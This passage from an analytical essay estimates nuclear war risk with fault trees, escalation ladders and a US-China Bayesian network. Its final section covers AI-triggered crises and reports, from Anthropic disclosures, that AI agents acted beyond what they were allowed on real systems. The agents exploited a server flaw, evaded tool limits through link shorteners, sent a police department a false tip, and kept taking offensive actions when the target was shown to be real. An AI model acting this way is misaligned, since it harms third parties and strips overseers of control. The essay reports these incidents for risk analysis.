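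If both countries act, moving submarines reduces the risk more than part-time alert does under both sets of assumptions, even though the starting risk is three times higher under one set than the other. A government could therefore choose between the two measures without settling whether leaders would ever believe a false alarm in calm times.

But the tree covers only inadvertent war, and either policy could affect the chance of a deliberate one. The researchers note that a country whose submarines are expected to be far away might exploit that expectation and launch a surprise attack from close range, or that one country might learn to detect when the other's forces are off alert. An analyst would need a second tree to tell whether such dangers outweigh the benefit.

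### Other models of nuclear war

Martin Hellman's *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) takes a simpler route. Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated the chance that a crisis like the one over Cuba would lead to full-scale war. As Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, set out the calculation, it multiplies four numbers:

- 0.06 events a year that could start such a crisis, from three in 50 years
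- a one-in-three chance that such an event becomes a crisis
- a 10% to 50% chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon
- a 10% to 50% chance that this use grows into full-scale war

The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The three starting events were the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Reagan's threat of another blockade of Cuba, and NATO's plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe. The number of starting events makes no difference in this calculation. One of the three became a crisis, which gives a rate of one crisis in 50 years, and the rate would be the same if there had been six starting events or only one, as long as one became a crisis. The range comes entirely from the last two numbers, for which there is no historical record.

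Hellman called his range a lower bound because it covers only one way deterrence could fail. He compared the danger to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, assuming that a modern plant fails catastrophically less than once in a million years.

He later decided that a long chain was unnecessary for a rough estimate. In comments for the National Academies study, Hellman (2020) argues that 10% a year is too high, since the chance of surviving 60 years would be less than one in 500. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because current policies could then continue for about 1,000 years before a war. That leaves 1%, or roughly 0.3% to 3%. The historical record supports the upper limit but not the lower one, which he defends partly with an informal poll of about 1,000 people, most of whom agreed with him.

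*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compares the risk of nuclear war before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber gun, that is about 1% a year before the invasion and 17% a year during the war. At the higher rate, the chance of surviving four years would be about 48%, so even that estimate is hard to rule out.

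Barrett's 2016 paper uses fault trees mostly to map routes to war that the earlier model leaves out. In one tree, a conventional war near Russia draws in American forces. The Americans then cross a Russian nuclear threshold, either because their leaders misjudge where it lies or because a unit makes a mistake. Russia uses a small nuclear weapon, and the fighting escalates to long-range missiles. AND gates join these steps because all of them must happen, and an OR gate joins the two ways of crossing the threshold because either is enough. A third route involves Dead Hand, a Russian system that can allow a launch without real-time orders from national leaders.

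Baum and colleagues go further and try to cover every route to nuclear war. Their model has 14 scenarios in two groups. In six of them, a state that knows it isn't under nuclear attack chooses to strike first, after a crisis, a proxy war or a direct war that has escalated either on purpose or by mistake. In the other eight, a state wrongly thinks that another state has attacked it with nuclear weapons. Four of those start with a real explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four with a false alarm. To get the annual rate of nuclear war, they multiply how often each group's starting events happen per year by the chance that one leads to war, then add the results for the two groups.

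They then decline to estimate the model's inputs, writing that this "would require considerable guesswork" and would probably produce badly mistaken results. Two of the three had worked on the 2013 model, which did give a number, so their refusal is partly a judgment on their own earlier work, although the broader model also has many more inputs to guess. They instead list 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, from which someone might later estimate the inputs.

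### Counting close calls

Even that first step is hard, because historians don't agree on what belongs on such a list. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (2019), counts only two crises, the Cuban Missile Crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, and estimates an 11% chance of nuclear war in 40 years. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, list a dozen cases. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examines 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concludes that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and the incidents never came very close to war. By contrast, Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes from its own set of cases that inadvertent nuclear use is more likely than was widely thought.

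The lists are also incomplete, especially for incidents outside the United States. Conn (2016), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, warns that her timeline for the Future of Life Institute covers only declassified American events. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of American incidents than of others, because the United States is relatively open.

Suppose an analyst takes each list at face value, spreads its cases over the 72 years from 1945 to 2017, and uses the 1/(n + 2) rule to estimate the chance that the next case leads to war.

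| List | Cases | Cases per year | Chance that the next case leads to war | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graves | 2 | 0.03 | 25% | 0.7% |
| Lewis and Aghlani | 12 | 0.17 | 7% | 1.2% |
| Tertrais | 49 | 0.68 | 2% | 1.3% |
| Baum and colleagues, without the Second World War | 59 | 0.82 | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The number of cases differs by a factor of 30, but the annual risk differs by less than a factor of two. A longer list makes close calls more frequent and each one less dangerous, and the two effects nearly cancel. With enough cases, the estimate is always close to one war in 72 years. The rule would give the same figure for a list of trivial equipment faults. Counting close calls therefore adds almost no information unless someone also judges how close each one came to war.

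Experts disagree most about that judgment. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks around 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the Soviets would have used it, if the reports are correct, since one of the two officers wanted to. But Baum and colleagues cite another account in which the submarine was never close to firing. An analyst who believes that account might say 1%, and calculation can't settle which estimate is right.

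### The engineering record

Fault trees have a longer record in engineering, where analysts can at least compare some estimates with what happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, among the first large applications, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that it had greatly understated their uncertainty.

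A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years by then, so the study's figure implied less than a 5% chance of such an accident. One accident can't show that the figure was wrong, but it gives some reason to doubt it. The study was better at identifying weak points than at estimating how often they would cause a disaster. It had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that had worried regulators most, and the accident involved a stuck valve and operators who misunderstood what was happening.

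Estimates for the Space Shuttle differed even more. After the Challenger was destroyed in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers said 1 in 100,000. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The estimates were mostly judgments, not the results of a full fault tree, but they show how widely people who know the same machine can disagree about its risk.

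Partial failures can help analysts estimate the risk of a disaster that has not yet happened. Hellman's example is the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tire blew out, debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concorde tires had failed 10 to 100 times as often as tires on slower airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Analysts could have used data from other aircraft to estimate the chances that a fire and a crash would follow. Hellman argues that they could estimate the probabilities of the untested steps toward nuclear war in the same way, using war games and past failures of conventional deterrence.

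The comparison has limits. A fuel leak on one aircraft behaves much like a fuel leak on another, after some adjustment. It is much less clear that we can infer what a president would do with ten minutes to decide from a czar's decisions in 1914 or an officer's in a war game. Hellman himself says that the many human factors make the method difficult to transfer to nuclear deterrence.

### Comparing safeguards and predicting decisions

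The National Academies committee came to a similar view in 2023. It thought that probabilistic methods, including fault trees, could help with narrow technical questions, such as whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended. For nuclear war as a whole, it saw the main difficulties as identifying the scenarios and assessing their probabilities and consequences. Its 2024 follow-up adds that a reliable analysis needs a description of every path to the outcome that is, in principle, complete. This standard is hard to meet, and omitting a path makes the total probability too low. More study doesn't always narrow the range of estimates, since an analyst who discovers a new way for a system to fail may become less certain.

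Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than absolute estimates, but the committee warned that calculating a relative risk generally requires an absolute risk estimate. Whether that matters depends on the tree's structure. If the accident requires every event in the tree, halving the probability of any one event halves the total, whatever the other probabilities are. But if several independent routes lead to the accident, the benefit of blocking one depends on its share of the total risk.

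In the 2013 model, taking US and Russian forces off alert whenever relations were calm would cut the average risk from 2% to 1% if leaders might launch on a false alarm in calm times, but would not change it if they never would. The tree shows that the two governments need to know whether their own leaders might launch in those circumstances, which sensor records cannot reveal.

The 1983 Soviet false alarm shows that a fault tree can leave out how close an alarm came to being believed. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, a siren sounded, and a red screen flashed the word "launch". Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50 and had "a funny feeling in my gut". The model by Barrett and colleagues treats this as one threat assessment that nobody promoted and adds one to n in the formula,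 just as it would for an alarm that every Soviet officer would have dismissed at once.

Unlike valves, people also react to changes in the rest of the system. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, an officer in Petrov's position might be more inclined to believe an alarm on the screen. An analyst who lowered the false-alarm rate in the tree would then have to raise the chance that somebody acts on an alarm, and there is no data on how much to raise it.

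## Conditional probabilities along an escalation ladder

Analysts can use an escalation ladder to estimate what happens after an incident, when leaders start reacting to one another. The ladder is an ordered list of thresholds that a conflict may cross on the way to nuclear war. Experts estimate the chance of crossing each threshold given that the conflict has reached an earlier one, and the analysts multiply these estimates.

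### How multiplication magnifies disagreement

Suppose a ladder has five steps. An expert who puts each step at 10% gets a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching the top. An expert who puts each at 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. A tenfold difference on each step becomes a 100,000-fold difference in the result.

The gap grows this fast only when the same expert is lower at every step. If experts were randomly high on some steps and low on others, much of the difference would cancel, and a typical tenfold gap per step would become a gap of about 170-fold over five steps. Random errors still build up, though. In a simulation in *Caveats on Bayesian and hidden-Markov models (v2.8)* (2016), errors with an amplitude of 0.3 in each probability produced an error of about 100% in a product of ten probabilities and about 200% in a product of twenty. Other assumptions about the errors gave figures as low as 50%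 and 80%. But people who worry about escalation probably worry about it at every step, so the gaps on a real panel are likely to add up more than they cancel.

Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer when people forget that each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose the leaders in a crisis are equally likely to be reckless, with a 50% chance of crossing each threshold, or cautious, with a 2% chance. The chance of crossing the first threshold is 26%. A crisis that has crossed it probably involves reckless leaders, so the chance of crossing the next is 48%, and after that it is close to 50%. The chance of crossing all five thresholds is 1.6%. An expert who used 26% for every step would get 0.12%, about one-thirteenth of the correct figure.

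### The Carnegie workshops

The main evidence on how much experts disagree about such steps comes from the Carnegie Endowment study, for which Jamie Kwong, Anna Bartoux and James Acton ran three one-day workshops in 2024. The workshops covered North Korea (held in Washington), Russia (London) and China (Stanford, California). Each had 12 to 14 participants, mostly nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters. The workshops produced 39 sets of answers from 36 people, two of whom attended more than one.

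Each participant read four one-page scenarios set in 2029, all of which had killed 25 people by the time the questions began. These are the four for China, from the scenarios that Carnegie Endowment published:

- Washington announces a storage site for nuclear warheads in Japan, and China tests a nuclear weapon. During an allied air drill, a Chinese missile downs a Japanese airliner and two fighters collide.
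- Taiwan buys an American missile-defense radar. A cyberattack disrupts its military air traffic control, two aircraft collide, and China later destroys the radar.
- Xi Jinping dies suddenly, 30 unarmed Chinese drones fly toward Taiwan, and a torpedo hits a Japanese patrol vessel.
- Chinese and Japanese forces fire on each other near the Senkaku Islands.

None of these crises starts with the failure of an AI system. The drones and the cyberattack come closest. In the succession scenario, Chinese state media publish an AI-generated photograph of a general's arrest, which makes it harder to tell who is in charge in Beijing.

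Participants then estimated the chance of moving between these thresholds:

| Threshold | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The initial crisis |
| 1 | 100 more deaths |
| 2 | The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state |

"Use" covered any detonation outside a country's own territory, so a demonstration blast over the open sea counted the same as an attack on a city.

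Participants wrote their estimates by hand on a printed diagram with an arrow from each threshold to every higher one. They had to fill in the five arrows between neighboring thresholds, but the ten that skip thresholds were optional. For the first scenario, they wrote down estimates for one threshold at a time and then discussed how a crisis might cross it, without revealing their numbers. The researchers wanted people to share knowledge without copying one another's probabilities. Everyone could revise their estimates until they handed in their sheets.

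### Twenty orders of magnitude

Participants disagreed by many orders of magnitude about the probability of nuclear use, and by even more about all-out war (threshold 5). For one of the China scenarios, their estimates of the probability of all-out war spanned twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis started afresh every second, the expected wait for an all-out war would be about 11 seconds under one participant's estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under another's.

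Those extremes correspond to probabilities of about 9% and 1 in 10²¹. If each is spread evenly over five steps, one participant gives each step a probability of about 62% and the other gives it about 0.006%. A gap of twenty orders of magnitude at the top of the ladder could therefore come from a gap of about four on each step. That is still an enormous disagreement, since one participant would think each step more likely than not and the other would think it almost impossible.

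The researchers hoped to learn whether a crisis with North Korea is more dangerous than one with China or Russia, and whether crises that start inside a country are more dangerous than those that start outside. None of these comparisons came close to statistical significance. A panel that is asked whether a drone collision or a cyberattack is more likely to lead to war could easily fail to show a significant difference too. Its organizers might do better to compare each person's answers with one another, since someone who gives high numbers for everything would then raise both sides of the comparison.

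Participants' professional backgrounds did not affect how likely they thought escalation was. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop after the adversary's first use than to continue to American use, and that if the United States did use nuclear weapons, the war was more likely to stop then than to become all-out. In another 19%, the estimates implied that the adversary was more willing to take nuclear risks than the United States, and in 10% the reverse.

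Participants also disagreed about whether the start of a crisis still matters after someone has used a nuclear weapon. Eighteen of the 39 had the same pattern of beliefs about nuclear escalation in all four scenarios. One participant in the North Korea workshop expected the four crises to unfold differently up to first use and identically afterward, and another expected almost the opposite. This disagreement affects how much of the ladder needs separate study for AI-triggered crises. If the original dispute becomes irrelevant after the first nuclear explosion, so does the software fault that started it, and analysts could use the same upper steps for every kind of crisis.

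### Each participant's favored path

With six thresholds, there are 16 paths from the initial crisis to an all-out war, depending on which thresholds the conflict skips. In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it is to predict the path. But their estimates implied, on average, a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out war would follow one particular path, and participants favored between five and eight different paths in each scenario. In one North Korea scenario, a participant was 99.999% sure that an all-out war would come straight from the initial crisis, and another was certain that it would come one threshold at a time.

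The Carnegie researchers present this as a surprising degree of confidence and can't tell whether the numbers or the comments are the better guide. Part of the apparent confidence may come from the arithmetic. Suppose a participant gives 20% to each step between neighboring thresholds, and 10% to the chance that the adversary goes on nuclear alert before there are 100 more deaths. The direct route to an alert then has a probability of 10%, and the route through more deaths has 4% (20% of 20%). Everything after the alert is the same, so 71% of the risk of all-out war lies on the direct route. Nobody asked this participant how sure they were of the route, and the figure might surprise them. People would have to balance their numbers quite finely to spread the risk evenly over many paths.

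### Return on risk reduction

The study's most useful idea for policy is return on risk reduction investment, the percentage by which the probability of all-out war falls if the probability of one step falls by 1%. For a ladder like this one, it equals the share of the risk of all-out war that comes from paths including that step. The table shows this measure for the same invented participant and for a second whose estimates are all twice as high.

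| Step | Return, first participant | Return, second participant |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to regional nuclear use | 1% | 1% |
| Regional use to US nuclear use | 1% | 1% |
| US use to attack on a US state | 1% | 1% |
| Initial crisis straight to alert | 0.71% | 0.56% |
| Initial crisis to 100 more deaths | 0.29% | 0.44% |
| 100 more deaths to alert | 0.29% | 0.44% |
| Probability of all-out war | 0.11% | 2.3% |

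The two disagree by a factor of 20 about the danger but rank the steps in the same order. Similarly, the probabilities in the workshops varied widely, but the rankings of the median returns were fairly consistent across all three. The top three steps in the invented example were also the top three in the study, where the chance of an early nuclear alert also had a relatively high return.

The Carnegie researchers acknowledge that some of this consistency comes from measuring everything against all-out war, because most paths to all-out war pass through the ladder's upper steps. A government that mainly wanted to avoid a first clash would measure against threshold 1 and get a different ranking.

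A 1% reduction is also much easier to achieve at some steps than at others. The steps with the highest returns come when one side has already used a nuclear weapon or is about to. At the workshops on Russia and China, the researchers told participants which step had the highest return according to the participants' own estimates, and asked for one practical way to make it less likely. Participants often struggled to think of one. Most of their suggestions, such as hotlines, were probably what they would have recommended before the exercise.

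For this reason the researchers recommend working on early alerts. Participants' estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that, if an adversary alerts its nuclear forces, fewer than 100 people will have died by then. Countries have alerted their forces before, so analysts have some history to study. AI could also plausibly affect this step, for example if software misread routine American flights as preparation for a strike.

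### Does the spread come from the method?

The Carnegie researchers argue that the uncertainty "is not a methodological artifact of forecasting" but comes from profound disagreement among informed people about how escalation works. Research on skilled forecasters gives this some support. It suggests that they mean different things by 10% and 1%, so if one gives 10% for a step and another gives 1%, they probably do disagree. A ladder may also uncover disagreement that a direct question hides. The organizers of the 2022 tournament write in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people tend to ignore tiny probabilities in most situations but overweight them when asked to think about them. Someone judging one step at a time seldom has to think about a tiny number.

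But every estimate in the study came from the same method, so the study can't show whether another method would have produced the same spread. When Williams and colleagues asked directly about a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, the 75th percentile of experts' answers was about 18 times the 25th, and for superforecasters it was about 15 times. The event is different and the measure of spread is narrower, but the Carnegie results varied far more. The Samotsvety forecasts for London, which also came from multiplying a chain of estimates, differed by about seven orders of magnitude.

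Some of the Carnegie participants also did not understand conditional probability when they arrived, and a few still struggled after practice. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes similar problems among specialists in esophageal cancer, who found the mathematical notation difficult and seemed to space their marks for neatness when they put several probabilities on one line. When the conditional probabilities are multiplied, the result reflects errors like these as well as real differences of opinion.

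Participants could also interpret the scenarios differently. The researchers set no time limit. Forecasters said a one-year limit would have lowered their estimates, while some nuclear experts said it would have made little difference. A participant who pictured the adversary's first nuclear use as a test over the ocean would give a lower chance of American nuclear retaliation than one who pictured an attack on a base.

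Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' point forecasts vary widely in general and that their errors have very fat tails, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve. A wide spread in forecasts about escalation is therefore weak evidence that escalation is especially mysterious.

Differences among the lowest estimates probably don't mean much. The Carnegie researchers say that 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 10¹⁵ presumably both mean that a participant thinks the event can be ignored. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives another reason not to take such numbers literally. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so a result much smaller than the chance of a flaw in the argument is suspect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a participant's ladder leaves out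 an important route, and that the chance of all-out war is 1 in 1,000 if so. That alone contributes 1 in 100,000. A participant whose ladder gives 1 in 10²¹ should then say about 1 in 100,000, and so should one whose ladder gives 1 in 10 billion. The highest estimate, 9%, would still be about 9,000 times higher, but the range would shrink from about twenty orders of magnitude to about four.

The disagreement about individual steps is probably real, but much of the disagreement at the top of the ladder comes from the method. Organizers could check this by asking the same people both ways and repeating the questions a month later to see how much each person's answers change.

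The researchers also regret using a different pair of countries in each workshop, because they can't tell whether a difference between two workshops came from the countries or the participants. They would now run the same four scenarios three times. They say that making the skipping arrows optional may have favored step-by-step escalation, although among participants who used at least one such arrow, using more of them didn't reduce the share of risk on the favorite path. They didn't ask for ranges because estimating 15 probabilities per scenario was already a lot of work. The exercise also helped less than they had hoped in understanding why people disagreed about the overall risk and in advancing the debate about how to reduce it.

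### A network for a US-China nuclear exchange

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events linked by conditional probabilities. When a user assumes that one event has happened, software recalculates the probabilities of the others. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) presents a network built with 20 subject experts and professional forecasters, in a joint project of the PAX sapiens foundation and the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization.

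Over two workshops, participants received forecasting training and then worked anonymously on a shared platform. The organizers first asked them directly for the probability of a US-China nuclear exchange before 2030, and the pooled estimate was 1.3%. Participants then proposed factors that could lead to an exchange and voted the deployment of US nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific the one with the most impact. Next, they proposed and voted on events that could lead to such a deployment. They then estimated the probabilities that connect the events, and the organizers pooled these estimates with an unweighted geometric mean.

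The probability of an exchange is 3.4% with US nuclear weapons deployed in the region and 1.1% without them. The table shows the network's results for each trigger.

| Trigger before 2030 | Probability | Chance of US deployment if it happens | Chance of nuclear exchange if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| China attacks Taiwan and takes control | 4% | 38% | 2.0% |
| China attacks Taiwan and fails to take control | 7% | 15% | 1.5% |
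| Korean conflict with over 100 deaths | 9.2% | 19% | 1.6% |
| Japan fights North Korea or China, over 100 deaths | 4% | 12% | 1.4% |
| China-Philippines conflict with over 100 deaths | 11% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| China seizes a rival's outpost in the South China Sea | 15% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| China drops its no-first-use pledge | 7.9% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| The US or China resumes nuclear testing | 7.2% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
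| China-India conflict with over 1,000 deaths | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.3% |

The two Taiwan probabilities come from multiplying an 11% chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds (36%) or doesn't (64%).

The last column follows almost entirely from the one before it. If China takes Taiwan, the probability of an exchange is 0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1%, or 2.0%. In this network, a war can make a nuclear exchange more likely only by making a US deployment more likely. If China conquered Taiwan and Washington deployed no nuclear weapons, the risk would be 1.1%, the same as in a period with no crisis, which is hard to believe. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought that an invasion would more than double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe anywhere in the world. In the network, even a successful invasion raises the risk of an exchange between the United States and China by only about two-thirds.

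Hu and colleagues also treat the triggers as independent, although some of the forecasters pointed out that a war in Korea might encourage an attack on Taiwan. They warn that several crises at once could be considerably more dangerous than the sum of their separate risks.

They are somewhat reassured that their 1.3% is close to the 1% from the 2024 survey, but that 1% was the superforecasters' estimate for a nuclear catastrophe anywhere by 2045. The experts in that survey estimated 5%.

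### How much of the risk depends on deployment

Hu and colleagues call US deployment the "single most consequential risk amplifier". It does triple the probability of an exchange, but they don't work out how much of the total risk it accounts for. If the probability of deployment is 4%, the calculation is

0.04 × 3.4% + 0.96 × 1.1% = 0.14% + 1.06% ≈ 1.2%

Only about a ninth of the risk therefore comes from scenarios in which the United States deploys nuclear weapons to the region.

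The 4% is uncertain. The network's diagram gives the overall probability of deployment as 6% when calculated through Taiwan, 5.1% through Korea and 3.9% through the China-India border, but these figures should be equal. They seem to differ because the network uses 3.8% as the probability of deployment if there is no attack on Taiwan, and again if there is no Korean war, and so on for the other triggers, although a Korean war could still happen in a year without an attack on Taiwan. If 3.8% is instead the probability of deployment when none of the triggers happens, adding the extra risk from all of them gives about 10%. The probability of an exchange is then 1.3%, which matches the headline figure.

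| Probability of deployment | Probability of exchange | Share of risk with deployment | Most that preventing deployment could cut the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.2% | 11% | 8% |
| 6% | 1.2% | 16% | 11% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 25% | 17% |

Even on the most favorable reading, three-quarters of the risk does not come from deployment. The last column is smaller than the one before it because some of the exchanges that follow a deployment would have happened anyway. Its figures also depend on the assumption that deployment causes the extra danger. Washington would be most likely to deploy nuclear weapons when war already looked close, so part of the difference between 1.1% and 3.4% may reflect how severe the crisis already was. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that analysts dispute whether such deployments deter attacks or provoke them. If they deter attacks, the mutual pledge of restraint the study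 recommends could increase the risk.

The organizers' network design also made deployment likely to rank as the most important factor. Participants had voted for it before anyone estimated its effect, and every route in the diagram passes through it. Nobody estimated what a rival factor would do in the same position, so the numbers couldn't have shown that another one mattered more. The study lists some of the factors it leaves out, including cyber operations, failures of early-warning systems, strikes on national leaders and unstable leadership, and says they might override the ones in the model.

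Cyber operations and early-warning failures are two of the most likely ways for military AI to start a nuclear crisis. The participants may have had them in mind when they answered the opening question about an exchange by any route. In the network, they can only be part of the 1.1% that remains when the United States deploys nothing, which the diagram doesn't break down further.

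## A fault tree for an AI-triggered crisis

A fault tree can include separate branches for cyber operations and early-warning failures, which the network for a US-China nuclear exchange leaves out. The tree below has three branches, and its top event is a US-China crisis that starts with an AI system. "Crisis" here means that at least one government threatens force or raises the alert level of its forces because of an incident. The inputs are round numbers that illustrate the calculation, not measured values.

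| Starting event | Times a year | Chance that it becomes a crisis | Crises a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed vehicle causes a collision or fires | 0.2 | 5% | 0.010 |
| AI-aided surveillance gives a false warning of an attack | 1 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| An AI agent acts without authority on the other state's network | 0.5 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Total | | | 0.017 |

Each row is an AND gate, because a crisis needs both the incident and a bad reaction to it. An OR gate joins the rows, so the rates add up to 0.017 crises a year, or one in about 59 years. The chance of at least one crisis in five years is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.017), or about 8%.

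If all three chances of an incident becoming a crisis were ten times lower, the annual risk would be about 0.2%. If they were ten times higher, it would be about 16%. If instead each could independently be up to ten times too high or too low, with every factor in between equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the average total would be about 0.037 crises a year. That is more than twice the original figure, because multiplying a rate by ten adds much more than dividing it by ten takes away. Uncrewed vehicles would be the largest source of risk in only 56% of these cases.

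### Collisions and misfires

In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. None ended in a collision. The 1/(n + 2) rule for events that have never happened gives a chance of about 0.5% that the next one will. If uncrewed vehicles took part in 40 equally risky encounters a year, they would have about 0.2 collisions a year, the rate in the table. The 40 is a guess, and a pilot who flies close on purpose may be better at avoiding a crash than an autopilot in a situation its developers never tested.

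A few precedents bear on the 5%. In 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. In 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved a retaliatory strike before calling it off. In 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and its operators had to bring it down in the water. Only the Iranian case, one of the three, would count as a crisis under the definition above. But these are famous incidents, and a complete list would include many lesser-known ones. In all three, people also acted against a drone, whereas a drone that killed sailors would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

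Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested how people respond to an accident with a new AI-enabled weapon. They ran a wargame in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president during a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese maritime militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, each team recommended rules for using the weapon. The researchers told some teams that it was accurate and others that it wasn't, and varied how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. China then either sought to escalate or tried to preserve the status quo.

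China's behavior had a significant effect on what the teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. After the misfire, 94% of the teams that had acted aggressively in the first move did so again, and 65% (plus or minus about 14 points) of those that had tried to calm things down turned aggressive. These figures can't replace the 5% in the tree, because the game started with a crisis already under way. But they suggest that the chance of escalation after a misfire depends heavily on how tense things were beforehand, so a single average for calm and tense periods may be badly wrong for both.

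### Who believes a false warning

If CNN's account of the chatbot and the Chinese ship is right, AI has already given the US military at least one false warning about China, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such warnings occur. The danger from each false warning depends a great deal on whether the people who receive it believe it.

Automation bias is trusting a machine too much, and algorithm aversion is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) illustrates automation bias with American Patriot missile crews in 2003, who trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down. The opposite happened in 1988, when the USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly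 identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

Kahn and her co-authors ran an experiment on both problems with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

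In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9%. These percentages are out of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it and the public had an 18% chance, after adjusting for participants' backgrounds.

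Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected the AI's correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because the trial counts suggest that it includes people whose first answer was already right. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own judgment.

One way to get the tree's 0.2% is to multiply an 8% chance that an officer accepts a false warning by a 2.5% chance that commanders or political leaders then do something that starts a crisis. If officers deferred as often as the public did, the product would be 0.45%. The experiment supports only the first factor, and only loosely, because cadets sorting pictures of aircraft for a few course points are under much less pressure than a watch officer. It also didn't test cases where a machine gives no warning and people miss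 a real threat.

Some evidence supports the worry that officers would more readily believe a system that seldom gives false alarms. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Agents on real networks

In 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed several cases in which its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, took unauthorized actions on real computer systems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the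 websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that a model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description.

The company says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were less serious than those it had disclosed in July and September, in which agents attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The agents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

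The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. This is a common-cause failure, so counting them as four independent events would be a mistake.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts presumably had nothing to do with hacking. An earlier review covered more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Four incidents in that many tests would be about one in 35,000, which is roughly 3,400 times higher. The second rate seems the better guide to the behavior of an agent that a military cyber unit has told to break into something.

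Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but a military might give that instruction. When the company's researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although its output acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

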